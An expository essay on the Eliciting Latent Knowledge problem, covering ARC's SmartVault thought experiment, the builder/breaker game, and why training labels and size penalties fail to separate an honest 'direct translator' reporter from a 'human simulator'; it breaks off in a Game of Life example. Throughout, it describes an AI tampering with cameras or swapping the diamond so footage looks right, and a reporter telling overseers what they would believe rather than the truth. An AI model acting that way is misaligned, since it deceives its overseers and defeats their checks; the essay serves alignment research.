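# Eliciting latent knowledge: why full access to a model's internals did not solve it

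## The guarded diamond: the problem and what the solver is given

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is to train an AI system to report truthfully what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. "Latent knowledge" means facts that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, named the problem and gave it its present form in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a thought experiment about a guarded diamond, proposed a series of training methods, and looked for a case in which each would fail.

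Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already studied parts of the problem as "ontology identification", the task of matching an AI's model of the world with a human's so that people can state their goals in terms the machine can use. When ARC announced its work, it called this matching the core difficulty. ARC narrowed the question to networks that learn from data and to plain questions of fact. It also gave the solver complete access to the network's internals, but that access has not been enough so far.

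A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, using a procedure called gradient descent, to lower the loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. When the trained network handles an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing its output. Anyone who has the network can read all of its weights and activations, but finding out what they stand for is much harder.

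### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery well enough, so they train an AI to do it. The core of that AI is the predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted footage, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second network rates highest.

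People rate only the footage, so the vault can use plans far too complicated for anyone to follow. For the same reason, the search doesn't favour plans that keep the diamond safe over plans that only keep the footage looking good. A plan may swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The forecast for such a plan accurately shows a diamond on camera, so people rate the plan highly and the search may well pick it.

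One could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and a world where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI seems somewhat unstable to them. Sending in a guard has the same problem, since a guard is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. Refusing to build such systems does not help much either, because if picking incomprehensible plans by their predicted results works very well, somebody will probably do it.

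Giving people more data may not help if they can't interpret it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both have the same readings, but only the drone's software can interpret the laser data, so it has the better estimate of the shapes and distances of the objects around it. They also specify that the knowledge is latent for the person asking the questions, a point ARC had left open.

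ARC's idea is to find out from the predictor whether the diamond is safe. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from a camera that no longer shows the room, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. The predictor's latent state is its internal picture of the situation, encoded in its activations. The solver adds a reporter, which reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no, the owner can discard the plan without learning how the theft would have worked.

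Christiano and colleagues also sketch a version concrete enough to program, in which the latent state is a list of numbers z. One component guesses z from the earlier footage and the actions, p(z | before, action). A second estimates z with hindsight, using the later footage as well, p(z | before, action, after). A third predicts the later footage from z, p(after | z). Training lowers the sum of two penalties: the distance between the guess and the hindsight estimate (the KL divergence), and the improbability of the actual later footage, −log p(after | z). Neither penalty contains anything about diamonds or thieves. The reporter takes a question and a value of z from the hindsight component and gives an answer, which a human judge scores.

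To reason about what a reporter would learn, ARC models the predictor as using a Bayes net to make its forecasts. Each node in the net is a variable, arrows run from a variable to the ones it influences, and each node has probabilities for its values that depend on the values of the nodes pointing to it. A node can be as coarse as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as fine as the voltage on one wire. Drawing a random example from the whole net is easy, since one starts at the top and works down, but reasoning from an observation back to its likely causes can be extremely hard. In this picture, the predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the proposed actions, infers how probable each combination of the remaining values is, and uses those probabilities to forecast the later footage. If it forecasts a diamond on the screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering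 must show up in the inferred probabilities.

The humans in the story reason with a different Bayes net from the predictor's. Theirs might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's has a node for each point in space. An honest reporter would translate between the two, but training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

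### What the solver may do, and at what price

The formal problem starts from what Christiano and colleagues call an unaligned benchmark: some network architecture M, a loss L, and an optimisation algorithm that finds weights for which L is low. In the SmartVault the benchmark is the predictor, trained on footage with no thought for honesty. The solver has to supply a modified architecture M⁺ and a procedure for training it, and may do all of the following:

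- read the latent state, so that the reporter works from the predictor's activations and not just from the footage;
- compute with the weights and activations, for example by running the predictor on many other inputs and comparing the results, or by scoring a candidate reporter on its size, its running time or the activations it draws on;
- add the question-answering part, so that M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M but can also, after producing everything else, answer a question Q in natural language;
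- change the training, either by optimising a different loss from the start or by training the benchmark as usual and then continuing with a new loss.

Training M⁺ may take only a similar amount of computation to training M, and ideally the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's. M⁺ must also run in similar time. When nobody asks it a question, its loss must be close to the benchmark's, so the solver cannot get honesty by making the forecasts worse. These limits exist because everyone would have a reason to build the unsafe vault if the safe one needed ten times the computation or forecast badly.

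Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, mostly study networks that are already trained. A solver of ELK can do the same, but can also change how the network is trained, rewarding some internal arrangements and penalising others. Christiano and colleagues still consider interpretability and ELK very closely related. If a researcher finds a neuron that seems to represent "the diamond is present", someone still has to decide whether it does, or whether it represents "a person would think the diamond is present". A fully specified rule for deciding this would solve ELK, because researchers could use it to automate the interpretation or as a training loss.

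The solver is not given the truth about the hard cases. Friedl and colleagues build this into their definitions by letting the developers' training objective depend only on variables the developers observe. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can grade its answers about rainfall against the report, but nobody measured sunshine, so the grades cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. Their impossibility theorem concerns training strategies that depend only on how the system behaves. ARC's solver can also use the model's internals, and Christiano and colleagues think this extra information is probably necessary.

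### Builder and breaker

ARC tests proposals on paper, in a game with two roles that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the humans might reason. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the same training could produce instead. The builder may challenge the test case by asking for more detail until it proves inconsistent, or by arguing that training would have found the honest reporter after all. If the challenge succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

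Christiano and colleagues keep both sides of the game informal for as long as they can. They compare this to a mathematician who only outlines a proof because anyone could fill in the details, and they treat a counterexample whose details are hard to fill in as a sign of error. They would count it as progress if the game ended with a method that nobody can break, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

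The breaker cannot win by finding some odd question that the reporter gets wrong. Three things need showing:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
2. The answer is clearly wrong. The question should concern something concrete, and the case should be a central one. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not.
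3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The typical evidence is a model that correctly forecasts the observable consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

A vault meets all three conditions if it predicts a sparkling object on the pedestal because it is about to put a replica there, and its reporter answers that the diamond never moved.

### What counts as knowing

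The third requirement depends on the concept of knowledge, for which Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. They do not expect a formal statement of the problem until somebody solves it, and until then they rely on human judgement. Derek Shiller's *Two challenges for ELK* discusses the related difficulty of telling a system's beliefs apart from its other representations. In the vault, for example, a predictor good enough to forecast what guards will do may need an internal state for "the guard thinks the diamond is there" as well as one for "the diamond is there", and only the latter is a belief about the diamond.

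ARC offers working criteria instead of a definition. Suppose that on input x the model gives answer A, "the diamond is in the vault", when the better answer is A′, "someone has taken it". Several of the criteria concern the question, which has to be about something in the world, Z (here the diamond's whereabouts), that has a plain meaning both in this case and in the relevant training examples. A and A′ have to be very different answers, and Z has to have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model also has to be able to predict what people would say about diamonds and thefts, real or hypothetical, and it has to be one that would answer correctly wherever people could judge Z correctly, at least if that lowered its loss.

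The other criteria concern the model's computation, and they distinguish knowing from predicting the footage correctly by luck. The forecast with the lowest loss must depend on Z. Some feature of the computation must reliably track Z, and that tracking must be part of the cause of the model's low loss. On the input x, the model's output must have a clearly lower loss than it would in a counterfactual where A was the better answer, and the same feature must be responsible for this.

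This partly answers Shiller's difficulty. The state for "the guard thinks the diamond is there" stays the same when a thief leaves a good replica, so it does not track the diamond and fails the test. The counterfactual criterion is harder to apply. A perfect replica produces the same footage as the real diamond, so it isn't obvious in what sense the forecast would have scored worse had the diamond stayed put, and Christiano and colleagues speak only of "some kind of counterfactual". A sensible reading would look at the actions. Given a plan that carries the diamond out, a predictor with no internal trace of the replica should have forecast an empty pedestal. But that is an interpretation, and Christiano and colleagues say they do not know how to test the criteria on an arbitrary case. They offer the criteria as strong evidence of knowledge when all of them hold, not as requirements for it.

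"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a chair to show how much one can settle without defining identity. Imagine an AI whose model of the world contains only constantly changing physical fields, and no lasting objects. Its overseer thinks in terms of solid things and asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. The AI ought to say yes, even though its model contains no such thing as "the same chair", because for the human, the chair's staying put explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Now suppose somebody secretly swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05. Then it is false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If the intruder instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time within that minute, people may disagree over whether it is the same chair, but it is still false that nothing happened. The reporter can therefore leave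 the question of identity open, as long as it distinguishes the ordinary causal history of what the camera shows from one in which someone worked to make things look ordinary.

ARC calls this restriction narrow elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The reporter does not have to teach people new concepts. If Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10 and he says 7, "chance" is an acceptable explanation even if tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, because people have no better account of such choices. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, people would normally explain that he learned it. But if a device has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer for him, "he learned it in school" is false and the reporter must not say it. The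 restriction excludes slow and subtle manipulation that no one would recognise, which Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with separately. They think there is a good chance that narrow answers suffice for using powerful AI safely, because the AI can keep people safe and they can work out the harder questions later.

Friedl and colleagues also say that there is no generally accepted philosophical theory of knowledge, but they deal with the missing definition differently. They represent a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which gives "honest" an exact meaning. This requires assuming that every system makes the best possible use of its model of the world, which is not true of any actual network. The looser criteria are probably enough for judging ARC's proposals. The objection about knowledge would matter if some method worked in every clear case and failed only where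 people disagreed about what the model knew. In 2021, every method that Christiano and colleagues had examined still had a counterexample in which the missing fact was something like a stolen diamond.

### Why one conceivable failure counts

A method loses the game if any plausible predictor defeats it, however unlikely that predictor is. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano had already defended this worst-case standard for alignment research in general. He argued partly on practical grounds that it is often quicker to think of one story in which a method fails than to find out how it behaves in real networks, that the stories can be very simple, and that the work does not depend on guessing what future AI will look like. The weightier reason, which Christiano and colleagues give in the ELK work, is that a method that works on systems about as capable as people may break down soon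 after systems pass that level. A method that depends on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure, and experiments on weaker systems might give little warning.

Critics reply that the predictors in these stories may never exist. Christiano agrees that real networks do not learn to simulate physics at a low level or derive conclusions from a list of axioms, as the networks in his stories do. But he expects powerful networks to do something like deduction, probabilistic updating and physical modelling as part of a messier whole, and he says he has seen no method that relies on this messiness to work. A big, messy network is more likely to have some part that is easy to interpret, but less likely to be easy to interpret throughout. If a method worked for the tidy cases and failed for the messy ones, he would work on the messy ones next.

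The requirement that a story be plausible does rule some stories out. *My research methodology* describes an AI that predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. Christiano found this story contradictory, since no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. He then revised the story so that the AI's model was merely lower-level than ours, or alien to us, and concluded that the same difficulty came back.

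These replies are a good reason to distrust a method that fails a toy case, but they do not establish that it will fail in any network that somebody actually trains. Christiano and colleagues guess in a footnote that messiness may change the size at which a method fails. For example, a method that breaks once a clean Bayes net passes 10⁹ parameters might keep working in a realistic network until 10¹² parameters. They call this a caricature, but a delay of that size could cover a lot of useful systems. They also say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters using several of the methods that their own counterexamples defeat, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter mentioned tampering. They think it plausible that this would work in straightforward cases, though almost certainly not for large models that carry out optimisation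 of their own.

So a counterexample in this game shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show how often it would fail. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%, and noted that his co-authors saw it differently. In *My research methodology* he had guessed, with a question mark, that there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter.

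## Why correct answers in training cannot identify an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues start with the obvious way to get an honest reporter, which is to train it on questions that people can already answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so its plans are simple enough for people to follow from the footage and the list of actions. Sometimes it tampers with the sensors, but only in ways that any viewer would notice. People answer questions about these scenes, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, and branches off before the part that generates footage.

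The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly once a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow its plans. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has a picture of the situation and describing it may be the most natural way to answer. Earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that after seven years of talking to machine-learning researchers about alignment, a large share of the optimists seemed to him to expect some version of this to work. He gave the example of an AI that buys a stock because it has inferred an upcoming merger announcement from a month of talks between executives, and he wanted the AI to tell its owner about those talks.

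But a reporter can get every training question right without reporting anything that only the predictor knows.

### Two ways to answer a question

ARC calls the reporter it wants the direct translator. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the predictor's inferred probabilities for the whole situation, not just for the footage.
2. For each node in the human's Bayes net, it computes a value from the corresponding nodes in the predictor's. For the diamond's location, it checks which of the human options covers the point where the predictor places the diamond.
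3. It answers the question from whichever human nodes a person would use.

The reporter that ARC fears is the human simulator, which gets to the same human nodes by way of the screen:

1. It takes only the earlier footage, the planned actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor.
2. It carries out the inference that a person would make after seeing these, and fills in each human node with what that person would come to believe.
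3. It answers the question from those nodes.

Christiano had already written the difference as a pair of formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, another of his 2021 posts. A person's model of the world consists of a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. A function called Answer turns beliefs about S into words. For a question q and observations ω, the two policies are:

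HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The honest version uses c, a map from the AI's histories to the human's. The dishonest version in effect replaces c with c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)), which computes what footage the AI's history would produce and then what a person would conclude from it.

Suppose the video shows a cat in a room. In one history the cat is there, and in another somebody has hacked the camera to play a recording of a cat. The map c sends the AI's version of each history to the human's version of the same history. The map c* sends both to "there is a cat in the room", because both produce the same video and a person would conclude that from it.

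Nobody has a general method for constructing c. Christiano and colleagues say they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translation would go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. To find counterexamples, they only need cases where the right translation is obvious.

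### Equal loss

The table shows how the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in three kinds of scene.

| Scene | What happens to the diamond | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a robber gives up at the door | It stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy tampering: a photo of the diamond covers the lens, with the tape in view | It is gone | No | No | No |
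| Undetectable tampering: the camera shows a flawless fake scene | It is gone | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the easy scene and the clumsy one. A reporter's training loss is the sum, over the labeled scenes, of the penalty for any mismatch between its answer and the label. Each label is what a person believes, and the training set includes only scenes where that belief is true. The translator gives the truth as far as the predictor knows it and the simulator gives the person's belief, so both have zero loss.

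More data of the same kind would still fit both reporters equally well. To tell them apart, the data would need a scene that people are mistaken about. People would either label that scene wrongly, which counts against the translator, or notice that they can't tell and leave it out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later used two worlds with identical predicted footage, only one of which still has the diamond. The simulator has to answer "yes" in both, because it relies only on the footage.

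This argument shows only that the labels give no reason to expect the translator, not that training will produce the simulator. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), written for general readers, Scott Alexander said that the machine would decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". The simulator is harder to dismiss than the endless silly rules that also fit any finite set of examples, because it follows a sensible rule, the one that produced the labels. Training rarely ends up with the silly rules. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", and they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needless complication to deal with it.

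In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also from 2021, Christiano gave a reason why training might even favour the simulator, which he then called the instrumental model. If the AI's model of the world is good, it already includes people and how they answer questions. The simulator only has to point to that part, whereas the translator needs a large set of rules that connect the AI's internal concepts to ordinary language. In his made-up example, the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, the translating part takes 10,000, and the pointing part takes 1,000. The simulator's full description is then 9,000 bits shorter than the translator's, so a learning process that prefers shorter descriptions would favour the simulator.

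He also proposed a way to cancel the difference. The learner first specifies both answering parts and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people talk, using N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half under the condition that the two answering parts agree on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would use language in the agreed way, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000. This only gives the honest model the same total as the dishonest one. To make the honest model's total lower, he relied on a second, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the ordinary labellers' mistakes. He called the assumptions behind the calculation "somewhat-heroic".

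By the end of the year, ARC no longer focused on a reporter that borrows the predictor's model of people. Even if a reporter cannot borrow that model, one with its own model of people may still be simpler than an honest reporter.

### Wrong labels

The two reporters score equally in training only if every label is right. If the owner even once answers "yes" about a scene where the diamond is gone, the simulator reproduces the "yes" and training penalizes the translator for telling the truth. Christiano had concluded in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* that if people keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing clever about them, training will end up with the simulator no matter how strongly it favored honesty at the start.

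Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised this problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. As the title suggests, the aim is for the learner to pick up the thing that people point at and not the act of pointing. By Christiano and colleagues' account, he was tentatively optimistic about current systems but expected trouble from sufficiently powerful ones, because the best possible predictor of the labels would always have to take account of the person pressing the labelling button. They regard his problem as essentially the same as theirs, but they start with the case of perfect data, whereas Yudkowsky concentrated on data quality. They reason that a training method that favours the translator when the data are perfect will also tolerate some small number of errors, while a method with no such preference may fail even without errors.

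They suggest several ways to get the number of errors down:

- Penalise only clear mistakes. For each answer A, the trainers generate an alternative A′, and A costs 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise. This way the simulator can't win by copying people's arbitrary choices. It works badly for probabilities, because if the diamond stays, "10% likely to stay" isn't unambiguously worse than "90%". ARC's answer is to have the reporter describe one definite outcome, drawn from the predictor's estimate of what happened.
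- Train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. It doesn't matter if people then often decline to judge, as long as enough cases remain where they are confident.
- Learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does no harm. But the trainers can't save examples by letting the reporter share weights with the predictor, since that might favour the simulator, and an honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases.
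- Look again at the examples that matter most. With a billion labels, the error rate has to be below about 10⁻⁹, and taking that much care over every label may cost too much. The trainers could instead use the gradients to find the few examples that push the reporter towards simulation, then relabel them or throw them out.

Christiano had also been strict about this earlier, in the comments on *A problem and three ideas*, the Alignment Forum copy of his post on honest answers. A reader asked whether the simple and careful labels had to match exactly or only in substance. Christiano thought they had to match exactly, because otherwise the simulator would do better wherever the simple labels were wrong. He expected to achieve this by comparing answers in pairs and judging only when the comparison was "a slam dunk".

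Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of 10⁻⁹ is achievable with realistic care, but they give no measurements to support this. Even if they are right, an honest reporter would only do as well in training as one that predicts what a human would answer.

### Labellers who know more

The ordinary labeller knows only what the footage and the actions show, so ARC considered three ways to get labels from someone who knows more.

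The simplest strategy is to have the person who planned the trick label the data. A trusted human operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other people who watch the footage, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training, while the translator usually gives the right one.

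To beat this, the breaker proposes a reporter that simulates a better observer. A person thought of the operator's trick, so the observer could understand it if the operator explained it. The reporter can therefore do the best inference it can with human concepts and check for all hundred weaknesses. It can match the translator's score without perfect inference, which would take an observer exponentially long if, for example, the operator had encrypted a text. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have found the weakness itself, so the reporter can find it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the translator also gets the answer wrong. So the training set again has no example that favours the translator.

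The reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses a fact that no person knows, such as one about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter trained to predict the operator's answers might not infer that the operator planned this, because a human operator who triggered the effect would probably have done so by accident and been as surprised as anyone else. They concede that an accident isn't the most likely explanation for such an event, but they think the reporter could plausibly generalise this way, since training contains nothing so improbable. They add that the most likely explanation might be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI now runs the vault.

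ARC's next proposal is to extend what people understand. AI assistants help them form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, and the operator then uses the improved understanding to plan and label harder tricks. The assistants must themselves be trustworthy. Alignment researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants, including debate and iterated amplification, which roughly break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that all of this works, because Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to these methods and believed the most severe ones would remain even if it did.

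Even with perfect assistants, people may not be able to learn what the predictor knows with the computation available. Gradient descent found the predictor's model because it fits the data, while people change their models through steps they can understand, and there is no guarantee that both processes reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does, which might well take much more computation to train. Since a solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the unsafe vault, people would reach that limit before they caught up. The bad reporter would then do the best inference it could in the best model that people could understand within the limit, and would miss any tampering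 that relied on knowledge outside that model.

This counterexample assumes that some things are easier to learn by gradient descent than by science, which nobody has demonstrated. In ARC's game, the builder could win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues don't see how the builder would show this, and I think the breaker has the easier task, since the breaker needs only one area where it is easy to predict what happens but hard to explain why.

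The third proposal is for people to adopt the result of gradient descent themselves. Christiano and colleagues base it on imitative generalization. The method searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that gives the best forecasts of the footage, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. To evaluate each change, it learns to predict how a person with AI assistants would forecast the footage after adopting it. An operator who has adopted the winning model then runs the vault and labels the results. If this works, people get the best model that the budget allows, including parts that they would never have discovered for themselves.

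The model that best forecasts the footage may drop the concepts of diamonds and robbers, or keep their names and change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. ARC hoped that people would keep these concepts while learning something new about transistors, but the search rewards good forecasts whether or not the concepts survive. People who adopted such a model could predict every pixel and still have no way to label where the diamond is.

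### Models without diamonds

ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats the world as made of. In the standard kind, shown by the chair example, the AI's model contains only physical fields. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for illustration but don't think them very likely. The AI's model could also be at a higher level than ours. For example, an AI might forecast the distant future from principles about whole societies that leave out what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal structure is neither above nor below the human level and people might not recognise it as concepts at all.

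Earlier researchers called this problem ontology identification. One version of it appears in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment. It concerns an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Even this goal is hard to write down. The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since carbon atoms turned out to contain protons, and protons to contain quarks. If they did know, they still might not be able to find the diamonds inside the agent's model of the world. The SmartVault's owner has this second problem.

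The earliest description of the problem known to Christiano and colleagues proposed solving it with bisimulation, which matches the states of two models by how they behave. They believe this approach fails because of a counterexample like the ones that defeat their own methods. They also consider John Wentworth's "pointers problem" essentially equivalent to eliciting latent knowledge. Wentworth asks which things in the environment, or in another model of it, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's own model.

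People may be able to resolve a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and their own by studying the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the output into video of us walking around and talking. Discovering the rules of the simulation unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could step through the simulation, watch the video, and look for the parts that correspond to tables and people. Finding the right correspondence might take only a few years, and it might be obvious once found.

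This is not yet enough to solve ELK. ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive, even if nobody ever has time to carry out the procedure. Without one, people have a model that forecasts well but must still work out how to connect it to what they care about. They can label some examples, but a naive search for a reporter that fits the labels may again return a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain how much of ELK lies in this problem, and said it might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. Much of the rest may come from predictors that learn or plan while they run.

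### Why the solver needs the internals

In all of these counterexamples, the reporter reads the predictor's latent state, though the simulator makes very little use of it. Internal access makes an honest reporter possible, because the latent state contains the facts about the diamond, but it doesn't make the reporter use them.

Christiano and colleagues grant access to the predictor's internals because correct answers in training alone can't identify an honest reporter. Many reporters get a good loss, and some of them will misreport scenes unlike those in training. The translator uses the predictor's nodes for the diamond, while the simulator uses only those for the footage and the actions. A regulariser could in principle use this difference to choose between them, even when both give the same answer to every training question.

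Christiano had also considered getting the missing information from outside the model. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* he suggested that AI helpers could design ever more ingenious sensors. The simulator has to model everything that people observe, so if the observations became complicated enough, translating might be the simpler course. He had doubts about this:

- People would have to ask the helpers what the new sensors' readings mean, which requires the kind of honesty they are trying to obtain.
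- Even a very clever AI might only be able to build more and smaller cameras, so that the simulator's task would stop getting harder.
- The simulator might find a shortcut that leaves out the details of how the helpers gather information.

He guessed that the approach would either work completely, because building sensors is easier than fooling them, or give the translator only a modest advantage. He found it strange to build physical instruments to get information the model already has.

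The same post contains an early attempt to use the model's structure instead. In the AI's model, the history with the hacked camera lies close to others where the hack is slightly worse and a viewer would notice it. The honest map c sends all of these to neighbouring human histories in which somebody has hacked the camera. The substitute c* jumps from "there is a cat" for the perfect hack to "somebody hacked the camera" for the slightly worse one. A rule that nearby histories should have nearby translations would therefore favour c. Christiano liked the idea but couldn't make it work, because he had no way to define which of the AI's histories are close without using the footage, which brings in c* again. Closeness is therefore much harder to measure than a reporter's size or running time.

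## Penalising the reporter's size and running time

Researchers can measure a reporter's size and running time without working out what the network's activations represent. Christiano and colleagues therefore began with these two quantities in their search for a regulariser, a penalty added to the loss to favour one kind of reporter among those that answer equally well. They hoped that the translator would be smaller or faster than the simulator, since it seems to have less work to do.

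### How a penalty settles a tie

With a regulariser, gradient descent lowers a sum:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss measures how badly the reporter does on the labelled questions. The penalty depends on the reporter's weights or on how it computes an answer, and λ (lambda) is a positive constant that sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode sets λ to 0.1, so each training step adjusts the reporter's weights to lower the judge's loss for one answer plus a tenth of the penalty.

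For the translator T and the simulator S, the difference between the two totals is:

total(T) − total(S) = [answer loss(T) − answer loss(S)] + λ × [penalty(T) − penalty(S)]

If no label is wrong, both reporters answer every training question equally well, so the first bracket is zero. The reporter with the smaller penalty then has the lower total for any positive λ.

The simulator reproduces wrong labels and the translator doesn't, so label errors raise the translator's answer loss relative to the simulator's. Suppose the translator's average answer loss is 0.001 higher than the simulator's, and its penalty, before it is multiplied by λ, is 1 lower. The translator still has the lower total as long as λ is above 0.001. But if λ is too large, a tiny reporter that answers "yes" to everything has the lowest total, because its smaller penalty outweighs its wrong answers.

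All of this assumes that training finds the reporter with the lowest total, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Most training already includes some preference of this kind. Engineers often stop training early or use weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and both tend to favour simpler networks. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter can't generalise to new scenes without either some such regulariser or a fact about which networks gradient descent tends to find. They needed a penalty that is reliably lower for the translator.

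### The size of a dictionary

The simulator has to contain the human's entire Bayes net, including the relationships between concepts, and a method for doing inference in it. The translator only needs a dictionary that defines each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. It can leave out how the concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already worked out what happens in its own terms. So a penalty on the reporter's size looks promising.

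In the pseudocode, the penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. A weight near zero adds almost nothing to this sum and has little effect on the answers, so a low sum is a rough sign of a simple reporter. Christiano and colleagues say this is probably not the most realistic measure and would have to be used carefully. They leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially every such measure.

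They also consider making the translator's task smaller by building a reporter that answers only questions about which places contain diamonds, or even a single fixed question. The translator would then need to define just a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model to answer well. Even one trustworthy answer could help, because trainers could then require a general reporter to agree with the narrow one.

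The counterexample is a very big predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human's Bayes net, so it stays the same when the predictor grows, but the translator can grow with it. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the translator has to define which arrangements of rigid bodies are people. If the predictor works with molecules instead, the translator also has to define which arrangements of molecules make up those bodies, and atoms or fields add more layers. At some point the translator becomes larger than the human's Bayes net, even if it covers only one narrow category of questions.

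The penalty then does harm. Without it, the labels leave open which reporter training will produce. With it, the simulator has the lower total.

### Gliders and cells

To show that this argument still holds when made precise, Christiano and colleagues work through it for an imaginary world that runs on John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours becomes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The people in this world can't see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000.

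The predictor has learned the rules of the game. Its latent state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. When new counts arrive, it discards every history that would have produced different counts and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. To forecast, it samples one of the remaining histories and reads off the counts.

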